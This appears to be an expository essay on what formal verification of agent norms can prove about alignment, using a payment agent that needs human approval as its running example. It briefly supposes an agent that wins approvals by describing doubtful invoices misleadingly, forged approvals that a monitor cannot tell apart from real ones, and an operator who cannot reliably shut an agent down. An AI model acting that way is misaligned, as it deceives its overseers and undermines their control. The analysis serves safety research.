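# What formal verification of agent norms can and cannot guarantee about alignment

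## What it means to verify that an agent keeps its norms

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a required property, either by checking every case or by deducing the property from a description of the system. Engineers have long used it on computer hardware, communication protocols and spacecraft software. Researchers also apply it to agents, which are software that acts on somebody's behalf, and to the rules agents must follow.

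For example, a company might let a payment agent read incoming invoices, prepare transfers and send them through the company's bank, on the condition that a human approver consents before any money leaves the account. The agent sends the approver a request, and the answer comes back over a channel, such as a messaging service, that sometimes loses messages. In a harder version of the example, an outsider can also forge messages, so the agent may receive a "yes" that the approver never sent.

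A buyer or a regulator would want to know whether anyone has proved that this agent pays only with approval. In November 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms that build such products. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reported that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond providing information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or invest. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). Fraud also makes forged approval a practical worry. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary of December 2026, discusses who should bear the loss when a fraudster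 tricks an agent into paying.

### Agents and norms

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Verification researchers use the word more broadly, for any part of a system that has its own state and a set of possible actions. By that definition, the human approver is also an agent, and so is the channel, which can deliver or drop a message. A multiagent system consists of several interacting agents.

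A norm is a rule that makes some conduct of an agent obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Designers need norms because they cannot count on every agent to follow the intended protocol. The usual reason, which Lomuscio and Sergot give in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, is that different parties with competing interests may program the agents, so it is unrealistic to assume that every agent will behave as it should. It then helps to describe ideal and actual behaviour separately and to study the difference.

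Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It can make do with one basic operator. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", and ¬ for "not". The usual definitions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces back as far as Ockham, are then:

- Prohibition: F p = O ¬p. Something is forbidden when its absence is obligatory.
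- Permission: P p = ¬O ¬p. Something is permitted when its absence is not obligatory.

If p stands for "the agent pays without approval", the company's rule is F p, which is the same as O ¬p. Permission on this definition is cheap. If no rule stops the agent from paying an approved invoice a week early, then early payment is permitted, whether or not anyone at the company ever thought about it. (The definitions look harmless, though conditional duties soon lead to paradoxes.)

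Obligation resembles necessity in its logic, except that O p ("p is obligatory") does not imply p, whereas "necessarily p" does. Agents can violate their obligations, so whether they keep them has to be verified.

*Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) describes systems in which agents use norms to decide how to act, and others in which monitoring and sanctions enforce the norms. For example, the payment agent might consult the approval rule before each transfer. Or the bank's software might reject any transfer without an approval attached, in which case it hardly matters how the agent decides.

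The rules themselves may also need checking, which is separate from checking whether a given agent keeps them. Alechina and colleagues imagine a legislator drafting traffic rules who wants to know whether some driver will have to grant and deny the right of way at once. The payment agent could face a similar conflict if one rule requires it to pay suppliers within thirty days, another forbids payment without consent, and the approver is away for six weeks. No agent, however well built, could then keep both rules.

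### States, runs and knowledge

Checking an agent requires a model, which in this field means a mathematical description of the agents and their environment, never a trained network. Raimondi and Lomuscio describe a common form, the interpreted system, in *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*. Each agent has a finite set of local states, and a local state holds all the information the agent has at that moment. Each agent also has a set of actions and a protocol that lists which actions are available in each local state. The local states of all the agents together form a global state, a snapshot of the whole system. When every agent performs an action, the system makes a transition to its next global state. A run is a sequence of global states linked by such transitions, and a global state is reachable if some run from a permitted starting point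 leads to it.

For one invoice, the payment agent might have the local states *waiting*, *yes received* and *paid*, and the approver *undecided* and *consented*. Leaving out the channel's own state, an ordinary run goes:

(waiting, undecided) → (waiting, consented) → (yes received, consented) → (paid, consented)

The system stays in the second of these states for a while if the channel loses the approver's message, and forever if the channel loses every message.

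Temporal logic adds operators that describe whole runs. "Always φ" means that φ holds at every state from now on, "eventually φ" means that φ holds at some state now or later, and "φ until ψ" means that ψ holds at some state now or later and φ holds at every state before then. The approval rule becomes *always (pay → approved)*, which means that whenever the agent pays, in any run, the approver has consented. This is a safety property, which states that nothing bad ever happens. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. The textbook chapter *An introduction to model checking* gives the example that whenever someone requests a floor, the lift eventually gets there.

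An agent that never pays anybody satisfies the approval rule, so a company that also wants its bills paid has to add a liveness property, such as the agent eventually paying every approved invoice. If the channel can lose every message forever, no agent can satisfy both properties, because an agent that pays without hearing back will eventually pay an invoice the approver never approved. Verifiers usually handle this by assuming fairness, meaning that a channel with endless chances to deliver a message will eventually deliver it. This is reasonable for many networks, but it is an assumption about the world that verifiers have to add to the model themselves.

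Many norms also concern what an agent knows, which epistemic logic expresses with an operator K. In this sense, an agent knows φ when φ is true in every reachable global state that it cannot tell apart from the present one because its local state is the same in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. The hen in the yard clucks all the time and the dog never barks. Every situation that sounds like this one contains a hen, but only some contain a dog, so Zoe knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

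The payment agent in its *waiting* state is in the same position as Zoe with the dog, because its local state is the same whether the approver has not answered or the answer got lost. If a "yes" arrives over a channel whose only fault is that it can lose messages, the agent knows that it has approval, since every reachable state with a received "yes" also has a consenting approver. If the channel can forge messages, a "yes" can arrive while the approver is still undecided. The agent then doesn't know that it has approval, even when it does, although its program hasn't changed. An agent that pays on every "yes" will still often have real consent, but only by luck.

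Here the modeller ascribes knowledge to the agent from outside, and this knowledge involves no reasoning or confidence on the agent's part. It depends on which states the modeller counts as reachable, so a modeller who overlooks forgery will credit the agent with knowledge it does not have.

### What "M satisfies φ" means, and how one finds out

A specification is a formula φ meant to express a norm or some other required property. Logicians write M ⊨ φ for "the model M satisfies φ". For the approval rule, M ⊨ φ means that no run of M, however unlikely, contains a payment without consent. Raimondi and Lomuscio's method checks whether M satisfies φ almost directly, by computing the set of states in which φ holds and comparing it with the set of all reachable states.

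Model checking does this automatically and exhaustively for a finite model. If the formula fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates it. *Introduction to Model Checking* (Katoen, 2013) includes a small program that shows why exhaustiveness matters. Three concurrent processes share a number x. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and a third resets x to 0 whenever it reaches 200. Although each process tests x before changing it, x can fall below 0. Suppose x is 200 and the subtracting process has just tested that x is above 0. If the resetting process sets x to 0 before the subtraction happens, the subtraction then makes x −1.

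Someone could test this program for a long time without seeing that order of events, whereas a model checker covers every possible order. The payment agent has the same flaw if the approver can withdraw consent after the agent has checked for it and before the money leaves.

Theorem proving deduces φ step by step from axioms that describe the system. A person or a program has to find the proof, and a program can then check each step. The proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as any number of invoices and approvers, whereas model checking a system with three invoices establishes nothing about four. When either method succeeds, it proves that M satisfies φ.

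According to *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), tests check a specification on finitely many inputs, proofs check it on all possible inputs, and runtime checks apply it to each execution as it happens. A runtime monitor is a program that performs runtime checks on a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's observable events, such as messages and tool calls. A monitor that can also block or replace an action before it takes effect is called a shield.

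| Method | What it examines | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model | φ holds in every reachable state, or on every run, of that model |
| Theorem proving | A finite or infinite mathematical description | φ follows from the axioms |
| Testing | The built system, or a simulation of it | No breach on the inputs somebody tried |
| Runtime monitoring | The trace of a system in use | No breach visible in the trace so far |

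The table is not a ranking. Tests of the built system and monitors of its use involve the real channel and the real bank connection, including features that no modeller thought of, but they cover very little of what the system could do. A monitor may also miss a forged "yes", because it can look exactly like a genuine one in the trace.

### Keeping a norm and being aligned

Whether the payment agent keeps the approval rule is a narrower question than whether it is aligned. As a working definition, an AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that anyone using the word has to say what is being aligned and to what. They find that some researchers use it to mean the reliable execution of tasks, others the avoidance of social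 harm, and others that advanced AI does not take over. In the working definition, the system as a whole is aligned to the intentions of its developers and users, and the limits exclude a system that faithfully helps a thief.

The word "reliably" also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions, and a propensity is more than a track record. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that a misaligned system may happen to do no harm and an aligned one may cause harm by accident, and argues for judging systems against targets fixed in advance. Formal norms at least meet that demand, because somebody has to write the formula before the check can begin.

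An agent can still keep a norm for bad reasons. Suppose the payment agent never pays without approval, but gets approvals by describing doubtful invoices in whatever way will get them approved. Every run satisfies *always (pay → approved)*. Or suppose it constantly attempts unapproved payments and the bank's software blocks them. The company's money is safe as long as the bank's check works, but the agent is not aligned.

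The norm itself may also be bad. If the company's rule accepts consent from any account with a manager's login, including that of a manager who left last year, an agent can follow the rule and still pay a thief. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) separates the problem of specifying desirable behaviour from that of getting a system to comply with the specification. Verification addresses the second problem and takes the specification as given.

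### From intention to deployed system

Any guarantee about the payment agent hangs on a chain with five parts:

1. **Intention.** The company wants no money to leave without the informed consent of someone responsible.
2. **Norm.** The agent must not pay unless the approver has approved.
3. **Formula.** *Always (pay → approved).*
4. **Model.** An agent with three local states, an approver with two, and a channel that may lose messages.
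5. **Deployed system.** A language model with its instructions and tools, a bank connection, a commercial messaging service, and a busy human being at the other end.

A proof covers only the link between formula and model.

Something can be lost at each of the other links. The norm omits the word "informed", which was in the intention. The formula does not record *which* invoice the approver approved, so if the agent handles more than one, consent to the first may count as consent to the next. The model assumes that no messages on the channel are forged, which may or may not be true of the messaging service.

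Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe much the same chain for software written by AI agents in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. They call the distance between what people want and the recorded requirements the requirement gap, and the distance between the modelled environment and the real one the model gap. A sound proof can establish that an implementation meets its requirements in every execution the model allows, but it closes neither gap. For example, a proof that stored data survive a crash may rest on a false assumption about the storage device. Intentions are also hard to specify. Krentsel and colleagues remark that a company may realise it wants human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Lahiri similarly argues that only the user can finally judge whether a specification is correct.

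Engineers divide this work into verification, which in Katoen's version checks "that we are building the thing right", and validation, which checks that it is the right thing. The model needs the same scrutiny as the specification, since a model-checking result is "only as good as the model of the system", according to the lecture slides *Quest for correctness*. A flaw in either may also go unnoticed for a long time. If nobody forges a message in the first year, the payment agent will have both a proof and a clean record despite the flaw.

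This affects what a seller can honestly tell the buyer. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a certificate stating that an agent "has been verified against specification φ" creates an expectation of safety that φ may not support. An accurate certificate for the payment agent would state that the modelled agent never pays before the approver consents, assuming a single invoice, consent that the approver cannot withdraw, and a channel that may lose messages but not forge them. The buyer could then check whether the messaging service is that kind of channel.

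## Writing a norm as a formula

*Always (pay → approved)* does not specify what should happen after a violation, and companies usually want rules for that case too. Suppose the payment agent's handbook requires consent before every payment. If the approver consented first, the agent must not file an incident report, because false alarms waste the auditors' time. If the agent paid without consent, it must file one. A new clerk could follow these rules without help, but formalizing them in the best-known logic of obligation produces a contradiction.

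### Standard deontic logic and Chisholm's paradox

Standard deontic logic adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic and explains it through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some worlds count as ideal because everyone in them keeps every norm, and O p is true when p holds in all the ideal worlds. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, list the axioms, and two of them matter here:

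- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If every ideal world satisfies "if p then q", and every ideal world satisfies p, then every ideal world satisfies q.
- D: O p → ¬O ¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, because at least one ideal world exists.

Now let a stand for "the approver consents before the payment" and r for "the agent files an incident report". On a day when the agent pays without consent, the handbook and the facts come to four formulas:

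1. O a
2. O(a → ¬r)
3. ¬a → O r
4. ¬a

Formula 2 gives O a → O ¬r by K, and with formula 1 this yields O ¬r. Formulas 3 and 4 yield O r. The agent must therefore file a report and must not file one, which D rules out. Roderick Chisholm published a case of this form in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them so if he doesn't. He stays at home.

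The two conditional rules have different shapes in this list, but giving them the same shape doesn't solve the problem, because the rewritten rule then follows from another formula in the list. If formula 2 becomes a → O ¬r, it follows from ¬a alone, since an implication with a false first half is true. If formula 3 becomes O(¬a → r), it follows from O a alone, because every world with consent satisfies "if no consent, then r". By the same reasoning, O a would also yield "if no consent, the agent must wipe its logs". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, formalisations in such logics are either inconsistent or violate some other plausible condition, such as the independence of the four sentences.

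This is a practical problem for verification. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover that took all four formulas as axioms could prove both that the agent complied and that it did not.

Formula 3 expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation, which van der Torre and Tan define as one that is in force only if somebody has violated another obligation. Any system that can fail needs such obligations. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues give the example of a sea patrol in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*. A drone must monitor a restricted area, and if it doesn't, a helicopter must. Some craft must intercept any intruder, and if none does, one of them must report to headquarters. Standard deontic logic handles these backup obligations badly because its operator describes only ideal worlds, in which the drone always monitors the area.

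Ross's paradox is a smaller puzzle about the same logic, in which O p implies O q whenever p logically implies q. "Post the letter" implies "post the letter or burn it", so a duty to post the letter yields a duty to post it or burn it. Gupta and colleagues deny that this is a paradox, arguing that nobody has any basis for adding the burning. A more common reply is that the derived duty is merely weaker, and that burning the letter still breaches the original one. That is right, but a verifier then has to check the original duty, because an agent that pays without consent and then wipes its logs satisfies "get consent or wipe the logs" while breaching "get consent".

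### Four repairs and what they cost

Dyadic deontic logic replaces O p with a conditional operator O(p | q), read "given q, p is obligatory". In the usual version it is true when p holds in the best of the worlds where q holds, so the logic needs a ranking of worlds and not just a set of ideal ones. The handbook becomes O(a | true), O(¬r | a) and O(r | ¬a). Gasparini and colleagues compute a ranking from such norms. One world beats another if it keeps a norm that the other breaks, unless the other keeps a norm that it breaks and that is at least as severe or not comparable. Applied to the payment agent, their method gives these ranks:

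| World | Norms broken | Rank if no norm is more severe | Rank if the approval norm is most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, no report | None | 1 | 1 |
| Consent, report | No needless reports | 2 | 2 |
| No consent, report | Approval | 2 | 3 |
| No consent, no report | Approval, report after a breach | 3 | 4 |

The best world without consent contains a report, as intended, and no contradiction arises. But the operator alone doesn't determine what the agent ought to do now. Deriving an unconditional duty to report from O(r | ¬a) and ¬a requires a further rule, and a poorly chosen one brings the contradiction back. *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) includes the ability to derive both ideal and actual duties among its criteria for a good formalisation. Van der Torre and Tan point out that dyadic logics have contrary-to-duty paradoxes of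 their own.

Someone also has to decide how severe each violation is. Gasparini and colleagues warn against inferring severity from legal penalties. If the typical prison sentence is six months for a robbery and 25 years for a murder, fifty robberies would count as equal in severity to one murder. They therefore only ask which of two violations is worse, and allow the answer "neither".

A different repair drops the operator O and writes norms as constraints on runs. With ∧ for "and", the duty to report becomes

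*always ((pay ∧ ¬approved) → report within k steps)*

where "report within k steps" abbreviates "report now, or in the next state, or in the one after that", and so on up to k. This is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds "next" to the temporal operators used so far. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, LTL and its derivatives have become the main specification language for agent plans.

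The deadline matters most to anyone monitoring a real system. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) check rules such as *always (search → eventually cite)* on the recorded tool calls of language-model agents. An unfinished record can't refute that rule, because the agent might still cite, so they check such rules only after the run has ended. With k = 2, a monitor can declare a breach as soon as the payment and the next two states pass without a report. *Specifying Robustness* (2013) defends duties without deadlines, correctly noting that it is meaningful to require a task to finish in finite time. Such a duty can be used in a proof about infinite runs, but an auditor can't use it to tell whether an agent that is still running is already in breach.

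Temporal constraints treat all failures alike. If the specification joins the approval rule and the report rule with "and", a single unapproved payment makes the whole specification false, whether or not a report follows. If the approval rule holds on every run of the model, the report rule also holds for any k, because no run contains an unapproved payment. A verifier therefore has to check the report rule separately, on a model in which the agent can break the approval rule. The model checker MCMAS has an operator for what holds when an agent behaves correctly, which distinguishes good states from bad ones within one model.

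Ordering events in time also doesn't resolve every contrary-to-duty case. Gupta and colleagues repeat an example from Prakken and Sergot: there ought to be no dogs; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs; and there are dogs. These are standing conditions, with no sequence of events to order. A company has the same problem if it bans shared logins but requires any shared login to be listed in a register.

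Gupta and colleagues' own repair uses answer set programming, in which rules and facts determine a set of acceptable worlds. Its two kinds of negation are "not p", which means that the program cannot establish p, and "−p", which means that it can establish that p is false. They write O p as a global constraint, which rejects every world where the program can't establish p. A constraint filters worlds without adding conclusions, so O r and O ¬r cannot clash. The constraint also lapses when the facts show a violation. With ¬a among the facts, the handbook leaves one acceptable world, in which the agent files a report.

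If ¬a is removed from the facts and the program may choose freely, it accepts both a world with consent and no report and a world with a report and no consent, without marking the second as worse. The duty to get consent lapses whenever consent is missing, so a checker that only tests whether a world is acceptable will pass an agent that never asks for consent and always files its reports. The encoding also maps O(q → p) and q → O p to the same constraint, although the difference between these formulas made Chisholm's case hard. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the difference lies in the world where one evaluates q. Their encoding is convenient for deciding what to do next, but anyone who wants to count breaches has to record them separately.

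*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) derives obligations from outcomes instead. In its Deontic Action Model Logic, each world has a number for its desirability. An action's value is the average of these numbers across the worlds the agent would consider possible after taking it, and the agent ought to take the action with the highest value. The standard test is the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are all in either shaft A or shaft B, nobody knows which, and floodwater is rising. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. The agent ought to block neither, because that averages nine lives saved, while blocking either shaft averages five. An agent who knew where the miners were ought to block their shaft.

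This logic suits the payment agent's uncertainty quite well. Suppose the agent has heard nothing, and paying is worth 10 if the approver has consented and 0 if not, while waiting is worth 8. Then it ought to wait. If late fees reduce the value of waiting to 4, it ought to pay without knowing whether it has consent, so the prohibition holds only while waiting is worth more than paying is on average. Cignarale also treats all the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely and leaves probabilities to future work, so a one-in-a-million chance that a "yes" was forged would count as much as the chance that it was genuine. The logic doesn't yet have operators for permission and prohibition.

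### Permission

So far, permission has meant only the absence of a prohibition, which is also how Gasparini and colleagues use the word. People also use it in a stronger sense, to mean that someone with authority has explicitly allowed something. The difference matters when rules change. A new rule against early payment causes no conflict if the handbook never mentions early payment, but if the handbook explicitly permits it, someone has to decide whether the permission or the new rule prevails.

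Temporal constraints cannot express explicit permissions. A constraint works by excluding runs, and "the agent may pay approved invoices early" excludes none, because the agent complies whether it pays early or on the due date. The only faithful translation is a formula that is true of every run, which adds nothing to the specification. *Eventually pay early* would turn the permission into a duty. Branching-time logics, which can refer to alternative runs, can express that *some* run contains an early payment. But that means only that the modelled agent is able to pay early, and agents are able to do many things they are not permitted to do.

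Engineers often write a permission as an exception to a prohibition. "No payment without approval, except below £50" becomes *always ((pay ∧ ¬small) → approved)*. The formula constrains the agent correctly, but a reader can't tell from it whether somebody granted the exception or forgot about small payments.

Gupta and colleagues' translation has the opposite problem. They turn "p is permitted" into a constraint that rejects any world where p is explicitly false but accepts one that leaves p open. Suppose an agent is permitted to pay early but decides not to. If the program records as a fact that the agent does not pay early, the constraint rejects that world, so the agent is not allowed to decline what it is permitted to do.

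Permissions that offer a choice are also hard to formalize. "You may pay by card or by transfer" normally means that either is allowed. In standard deontic logic, permission to pay by card already implies permission to pay by card or by transfer. If this second permission also implied permission to pay by transfer, any permission would imply every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* groups this free-choice puzzle with Ross's paradox because both depend on the rule that if a statement is obligatory (O) or permitted (P), so are its logical consequences.

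### Conflicts between norms

Standard deontic logic rules out conflicts of duty. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) proves ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p) from the logic's axioms, which means that p and not-p cannot both be obligatory. But real rulebooks contain conflicts. In Sartre's dilemma, a man ought to join the French resistance and ought to stay home with his aged mother, but he cannot do both.

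The repairs treat conflicts between norms differently. Gupta and colleagues let each of Sartre's duties suspend the other, which leaves two acceptable worlds and no guidance on which to choose. Gasparini and colleagues require a set of norms without conflicts and leave finding the conflicts to other methods. Cignarale allows several actions to tie for the highest value and doesn't try to break the tie. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) treats duties as defaults with exceptions. For example, you ought not to kill Fido the dog, but you ought to if Fido is attacking a child. A company could similarly let a court order override the approval rule. Such exceptions work well for conflicts that somebody has foreseen.

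Conflicts between temporal constraints are easy to overlook. For example, *always (invoice → pay within 30 days)* and *always (pay → approved)* both hold in runs where the approver answers in time, so they pass a test for logical consistency. But no agent can guarantee both, because the agent does not control the approver. The right test is for realisability, which means that some agent could satisfy the formula whatever its environment does. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes FRET, a tool that turns structured English into temporal logic and passes the result to engines that test for realisability.

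### Checking the formula before trusting it

A failed check gives the verifier a counterexample to study. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* notes that most model checkers provide no further information when a check succeeds. But a badly written formula can easily pass the check.

A common reason is vacuous truth. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives a definition that goes back to Beer and colleagues, under which a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula would not change the result of the check. To test the approval rule, a verifier can replace *approved* with *false* and check *always (pay → false)*. If that also holds, the modelled agent never pays, so the original rule holds regardless of approval.

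Some formulas are vacuous regardless of the system they are checked against. Suppose the company wants every payment approved and logged, and an engineer writes *always (pay → (approved ∨ (approved ∧ logged)))*, with ∨ for "or". The logging part has no effect, because approval alone satisfies the formula. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) detects this before any system exists by replacing each elementary statement in turn with *false* and checking whether the formula still means the same thing.

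*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) contrasts vacuity checks, which alter the specification, with checks that alter the system. In the second kind, the verifier deliberately breaks the model, for example by deleting the step where the agent waits for a "yes", and runs the check again. If the approval rule still holds, its formula is wrong. A broken model also produces the unapproved payments needed to test the report rule, which holds vacuously without them.

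*Oracles That Cannot Fail* also describes a subtler mistake, in which a fault in the system also changes the expected value it is checked against. Its example is a set of engine-control benchmarks whose requirements bound a quantity that the model under test computes. The paper hypothesizes that this could cause missed faults but does not measure whether it does. The payment agent's formula could easily have the same flaw. If *approved* refers to the agent's own record that a "yes" arrived, an agent that writes that record without receiving a "yes" passes every time. The formula should refer to the approver's state instead.

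People can also look at example runs. In interviews that *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites, 8 of 30 practitioners named inspecting examples as their check on whether a property is real, and 7 named deliberate breakage, known as mutation testing. Three runs would tell the company a lot about the approval rule:

- The agent requests consent, receives it and pays. The formula should accept this.
- The agent requests consent, pays, and then receives consent. The formula should reject this.
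- The approver consents to invoice 1, and the agent pays invoices 1 and 2. The formula should reject this as well, but it accepts it if *approved* stays true after the first payment.

Reading a formula is a poor way to check that it expresses the intended norm. *STL* (2023) concludes from tests with people that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently interpretable, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are to interpret.

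### How well language models translate English into logic

Since few people can write these formulas, many researchers have language models do it. They usually count a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula. Several sets of results appeared in 2026:

- Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested two frontier language models in November, along with small translators that run on a robot.
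- Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas of varied structure and gave each one four English wordings.
- Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from software documents, had six language models translate each five times, and judged the 450 formulas by hand.

| Test | Best result | Correct |
|---|---|---|
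| Schön and colleagues: 678 robot instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% |
| Schön and colleagues: 1,992 sentences with formula shapes absent from the training data of the small translators | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
| Schön and colleagues: 599 commands to a mine rover | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.2% |
| Bayat and colleagues: 5,900 abstract sentences | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0% |
| Bayat and colleagues: instructions for a specific robot task | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.4% |
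| Newcomb and Ochoa: 15 requirements, first attempt | GPT 5.2 | 83% |

GPT-6 Astra came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 on all three of Schön and colleagues' tests. The 74% comes from sentences based on Bayat and colleagues' data, so it suggests progress since Claude Opus 4.7, though the two studies selected formulas differently and used different prompts.

Bayat and colleagues found that translation accuracy falls as the target formula becomes more complex, while the length of the English sentence has a weaker and less consistent effect. This helps explain the much higher accuracy on older benchmarks, such as the 94.5% to 96.7% that *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports for short, regular formulas. Accuracy also drops when the translator has to connect words to the right elements of a particular system, which *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal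 Logic Translation* (2025) calls grounding. Some errors came from the English sentences themselves. After reviewing the sentences that every language model got wrong, Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about ten points.

The two requirements that language models handled worst in Newcomb and Ochoa's study both concerned permission and exclusion, so the failures are more informative about norms than the averages are. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models got it right on 17% of first attempts. The other allowed only the person who started a call to talk while the others listened, and they got it right on 27%. The typical mistake on the override rule was an implication in the wrong direction. The payment agent's rule would have the same fault if "the agent may pay except while the account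 is frozen" were translated as *always (¬frozen → may pay)*. That formula is true whenever the account is frozen, whatever the agent does. The company needs *always (pay → ¬frozen)*. Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 23 faults in which the formula could be true even though someone had broken the requirement. This is the worst kind of error for a verifier because the check then succeeds.

Some designs limit translation errors. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to turn the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it before continuing. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), the language model fills in obligations from a short list of permitted forms instead of writing temporal logic. Trusted code then rejects unknown tools and malformed entries before compiling the rest. On 97 user tasks, every obligation the model proposed passed this filter. The filter guarantees that a formula is well formed and refers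 to real tools, but it may still be the wrong formula. Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by writing their rules directly in terms of the agent's tools and their arguments, so whoever writes the rules must know both the tools and the logic.

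## Which alignment properties can be stated exactly

Temporal logic cannot express everything people want from an aligned agent, even if the translation from English is perfect. Some of it depends on what a person knows, what an operator can do, or how the agent would have acted in other circumstances. Other logics can express much of this, but verification with them requires more information about the agent and the people around it.

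### Conduct visible in a single run

The approval rule is a trace property, which *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines as a set of runs. A system has the property if all its runs belong to the set, so each run can be checked on its own. The paper also gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file.

Rules such as *always (pay → approved)*, which allows only approved payments, suit agents that act by calling tools. The specification language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) has operators such as Before, After and Forall, which apply to tool calls and can refer to their arguments and outputs. A company could use it to require consent to an invoice before any payment with the same invoice number. But a formula restricts only the events it names. If the payment agent can also issue refunds, it can send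 money out of the account without approval and still satisfy *always (pay → approved)*.

### What the operator knows

Oversight only works if somebody finds out about a problem. Write K_op for "the operator knows that". The requirement that the operator knows of any danger is then

*always (danger → K_op danger)*

The operator always knows when the system is in a dangerous state only if no dangerous state looks to the operator like a safe one. An alarm that takes a second to arrive violates this condition, because during that second the operator's screen looks the same as it would in a safe state. A more practical version allows the alarm k steps to arrive. If the alarm channel can lose every message, no value of k is large enough.

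The formula can also hold when the operator is unaware that anything is wrong. Formally, an operator knows whatever is true in every state they cannot tell apart from the present one. If they know p and know that p implies q, both are true in all of those states, so q is too, and the operator knows q. The operator therefore counts as knowing every logical consequence of what is on the screen, including a danger that would take someone a week to work out from the logs.

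Applying K to a language model requires deciding what its local state is. The natural choice is the text it has been working from, since its weights don't change while it runs. The payment agent then knows that it has approval if the approver has consented in every reachable state with the same text. This definition doesn't depend on what the network computes from that text. If the approver's "yes" is in the middle of a two-hundred-page email thread, the agent knows it has approval even if the network misses that line and the agent asks again.

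In common digital signature schemes, the public key mathematically determines the secret signing key, so an agent that has read the public key counts as knowing the signing key. A verifier therefore could not prove *¬K_agent signing-key*, the statement that the agent does not know the signing key, even if no computer could derive the key in practice.

The operator K can't express mistaken beliefs either, because an agent knows φ in this sense only if φ is true. After a forged "yes", the network may write that the approver has consented and act accordingly, but we can use K only to say that the agent doesn't know the approver has consented. So "the agent knows φ" describes the information in the agent's input, not what the network represents or believes.

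The operator is still useful for negative results. If the agent doesn't know whether it has approval, the same input can occur with and without approval. No training or programming can then make the agent pay in exactly the approved cases, so the designers have to change the channel through which the agent learns of approval.

### The power to switch the agent off

An operator who knows about a danger also needs to be able to stop it. Logics of strategic ability use the notation ⟨⟨op⟩⟩ φ, which means that the operator has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. A basic requirement is then

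*always ⟨⟨op⟩⟩ eventually off*

The strategy has to work against everything the agent can do in the model, so the formula doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. This fits the conclusion of *The Law of Stop* (2026), which cites research on switching agents off as evidence that nobody can ensure a stop from inside the agent, and argues for permissions and external controls that don't depend on it.

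But the formula can be true without helping the operator. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, describe a banker who has set the code of a safe to 23087. A robber stands in front of the safe, and a wrong code will lock him in the vault. He has a strategy that opens it, typing 23087, and he knows that such a strategy exists, but he doesn't know which one it is. Putting K in front of the formula doesn't solve this, because in every state he considers possible some code works, even though it is a different code each time.

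An operator could be in the same position. Suppose the payment agent is running on one of two servers, the operator doesn't know which, and sending a shutdown command to the wrong one locks the operator out. A working command always exists, but the operator can't reliably choose it.

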